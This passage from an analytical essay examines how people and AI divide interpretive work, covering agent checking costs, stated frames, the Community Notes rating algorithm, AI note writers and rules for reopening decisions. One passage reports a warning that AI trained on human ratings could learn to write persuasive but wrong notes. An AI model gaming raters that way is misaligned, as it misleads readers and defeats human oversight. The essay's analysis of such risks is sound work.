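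### Separate subtasks

People and machines can also work on separate parts of a case without either depending on what the other selects. Software could calculate a patient's risk while a nurse asks her who is looking after her child. A mistake in one part then does not automatically spread to the other. The recent meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives this approach some support, since results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a task.

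The size of each task given to a machine affects how much work it takes to check. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which supplied the data. More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task estimated to take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These estimates of task length were automated.

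If checking a day of one agent's work takes two hours, checking three agents' work takes six. This raises c in the deferral rule, which gives people a reason to check less just as each result contains more decisions. They could instead divide the job into smaller parts and check the ones that later parts depend on, such as the agent's understanding of what the client wanted.

### Frames, alternatives and sources

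However people divide the work, whoever receives a result needs to see what it depends on. Razeghi proposes that a system state its frame, a versioned record of the sources, scope and values it works under, which he calls an artificial horizon. Users must be able to see the frame, and the organisation must log every change to it. The frame must also control the system's prompts and searches, not just serve as a label. He also wants the system to show competing readings side by side, link claims to passages and preserve disagreements in the record. A named person would authorise any decision that is hard to reverse.

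With these features, the park keeper's chatbot might show him that it used the 2019 by-law and no disability regulations. It would also show one reading that excludes mobility scooters and another that treats them as wheelchairs, with the passage supporting each, so he would at least know that the question was open.

It is less certain that he would look, because many readers in the poetry experiment never opened the alternative interpretations. A keeper with someone waiting at the gate may be more hurried than those readers, or more careful because his decision affects her. Neither the experiment nor Razeghi's conceptual paper measures how often people open a cited source. Razeghi warns of "false transparency", in which a system gives long explanations that do not help anyone challenge the result.

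The evidence favours putting an important disagreement in the answer itself. The chatbot could begin, "Open the gate if the disability regulations apply; I have not checked them." A stated frame can be useful even if nobody reads it. If the record includes the version of the by-law, a program can compare it with the council's current version and withhold the answer when they differ.

### Community Notes

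Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, divides interpretation between people and AI systems on a large scale. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them. Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on the programme, had proposed this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). They argued that people trust the notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them.

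A simple majority does not decide which notes appear. The core of the algorithm explains each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how generous this rater is. The two f terms multiplied together measure how well the note's slant suits the rater's outlook. The note's helpfulness score, i(note), is what remains.

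Suppose nine raters have an outlook of −1, one has an outlook of +1, and μ + i(rater) is 0.4 for all of them. The nine rate a note helpful (1), and the tenth rates it unhelpful (0). The average rating is 0.9, but the formula fits the ratings with a slant of −0.5 and a score of only 0.1. If all ten had rated the note helpful, its score would be 0.6. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, but the example shows why a note needs support from people who usually disagree.

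In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how Community Notes worked in June 2026. They run the system for SpaceXAI and built its largest AI writer, the Community Writer. That writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes that raters judged helpful enough to show, while using 22 per cent of all ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had no note proposed by a person and 30 per cent had none proposed by AI. By late September 2026, the daily number of notes shown was 86 per cent higher than before AI writers joined.

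AI has probably extended the programme a good deal, although a comparison over time cannot separate its effect from other changes. Miller and his co-authors infer that where only AI wrote a note, people had found it good enough. But some of those people may never have considered writing one, and others may have lost interest because AI writers were faster. Li and colleagues had listed that loss of motivation as a risk.

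### Who decides what the raters see

Raters make the final decision on which notes appear, but machine predictions affect which notes reach them. The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts will get a helpful note. In its largest feed, the model passes 17.1 per cent of posts to the writers. This filtering reduces the feed's coverage of posts on which a person's note was rated helpful from 73.4 per cent to 55.8 per cent. People can still write notes on the posts that the model filters out.

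Another model, trained on past ratings, rejects drafts that it predicts raters will dislike. A further check compares each draft with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures. After submission, a program checks the incoming ratings every minute and may delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. Miller and colleagues designed these steps to save volunteers' time, and the steps appear to do so.

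These models estimate what people value, but Agrawal and his co-authors assigned judging that to people. The arrangement is still safer than a machine acting on its estimates alone, because people rate the notes that the model doesn't reject, and their ratings correct later predictions. But raters cannot correct predictions about notes they never see. If public taste changed, the model might keep rejecting notes that people had begun to want. The platform could detect this by sending raters a small random sample of the rejected drafts.

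Li and colleagues warn that AI trained to earn high ratings from people could learn to write notes that persuade both sides but are wrong. Miller and colleagues measure ratings, views and speed, none of which would show that a note is wrong. Someone would have to check a sample of notes for accuracy without relying on the ratings.

### Writing separately and writing together

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X over three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13 per cent reached helpful status, against 18 per cent of the human notes. But X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes often came later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly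 higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The AI's advantage was smallest among raters with strong political leanings, especially on the right, and there was little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which AI drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and AI revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions produced by early May. Later versions scored higher than first drafts on average, so people's suggestions seem to have helped. But only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of notes by people alone.

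These results do not show that joint writing makes notes worse. About three quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other kind of note, and those posts may have been harder to write about. The collaborative notes also had a median of only five raters, and a note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear. Razeghi hopes that readers and systems will revise an interpretation over several rounds, but of the people who rated a first version, 40.9 per cent came back to rate the second and 21.7 per cent the fifth.

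The AI adopted 37.7 per cent of the suggestions that criticised sources but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement. That may be right for a factual note, but in a decision about a patient's care, a system that did the same would accept the patient's corrections to her record and disregard her wishes.

### When to reopen a settled reading

A note that people have approved can become wrong or unnecessary in a new context. Suppose a note correctly explains that a photograph shows a flood from 2019, not last week. If someone then uses the photograph to illustrate an article about the 2019 flood, the note is still true, but attaching it would wrongly suggest that the article made an error. Li and colleagues see reusing notes as a way to reduce the number of ratings needed, and they suggest letting users reject the match without rejecting the note.

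Collaborative Notes has rules for revising a note on a post. Before replacing a version, the system assesses whether the story has changed, whether it should adopt earlier suggestions and whether the new version differs enough to matter. It readily replaces unhelpful notes but requires a strong reason to replace helpful ones, unless they prove inaccurate. According to De and colleagues, a note's status locks after two weeks without changes. The lock prevents endless disputes, but the story can still change after the status is locked.

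Razeghi suggests recording, along with a decision, the conditions under which people would revisit it. In other settings, these could include:

- A change in something the reading relied on, such as the version of a by-law or the order of a list.
- A new use, as when an insurer obtains a score that the clinic calculated for its waiting list.
- Higher stakes. With error rates of 0.05 and 0.04 and a review cost of 20, a person should look again once an error would cost more than 2,000.
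- Ten or more errors in a random sample of 100.
- An update to the software or a change of reviewer, since the old error rates may no longer apply.
- A new fact from the person affected, such as a claimant's fall.
- An expiry date, for readings that nobody expects to stay correct.

Reopening every interpretation after every change would be too expensive. Reopening one is worthwhile when pL > c, where p is the chance that it is now wrong and a fresh look would correct it, L is the loss from leaving the error in place, and c is the cost of the fresh look. If L is 1,000 and c is 20, reopening breaks even when p is 2 per cent. If L is only 50, p must exceed 40 per cent.

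Software can monitor recorded changes, but people have to report the rest. The fasting patient's doctor might write, "The score overstates her risk because she was fasting at Monday's test. Look again if anyone schedules an operation, or if she is eating normally and still feels dizzy." A program can check the operating list every hour, but someone has to ask her about the dizziness.
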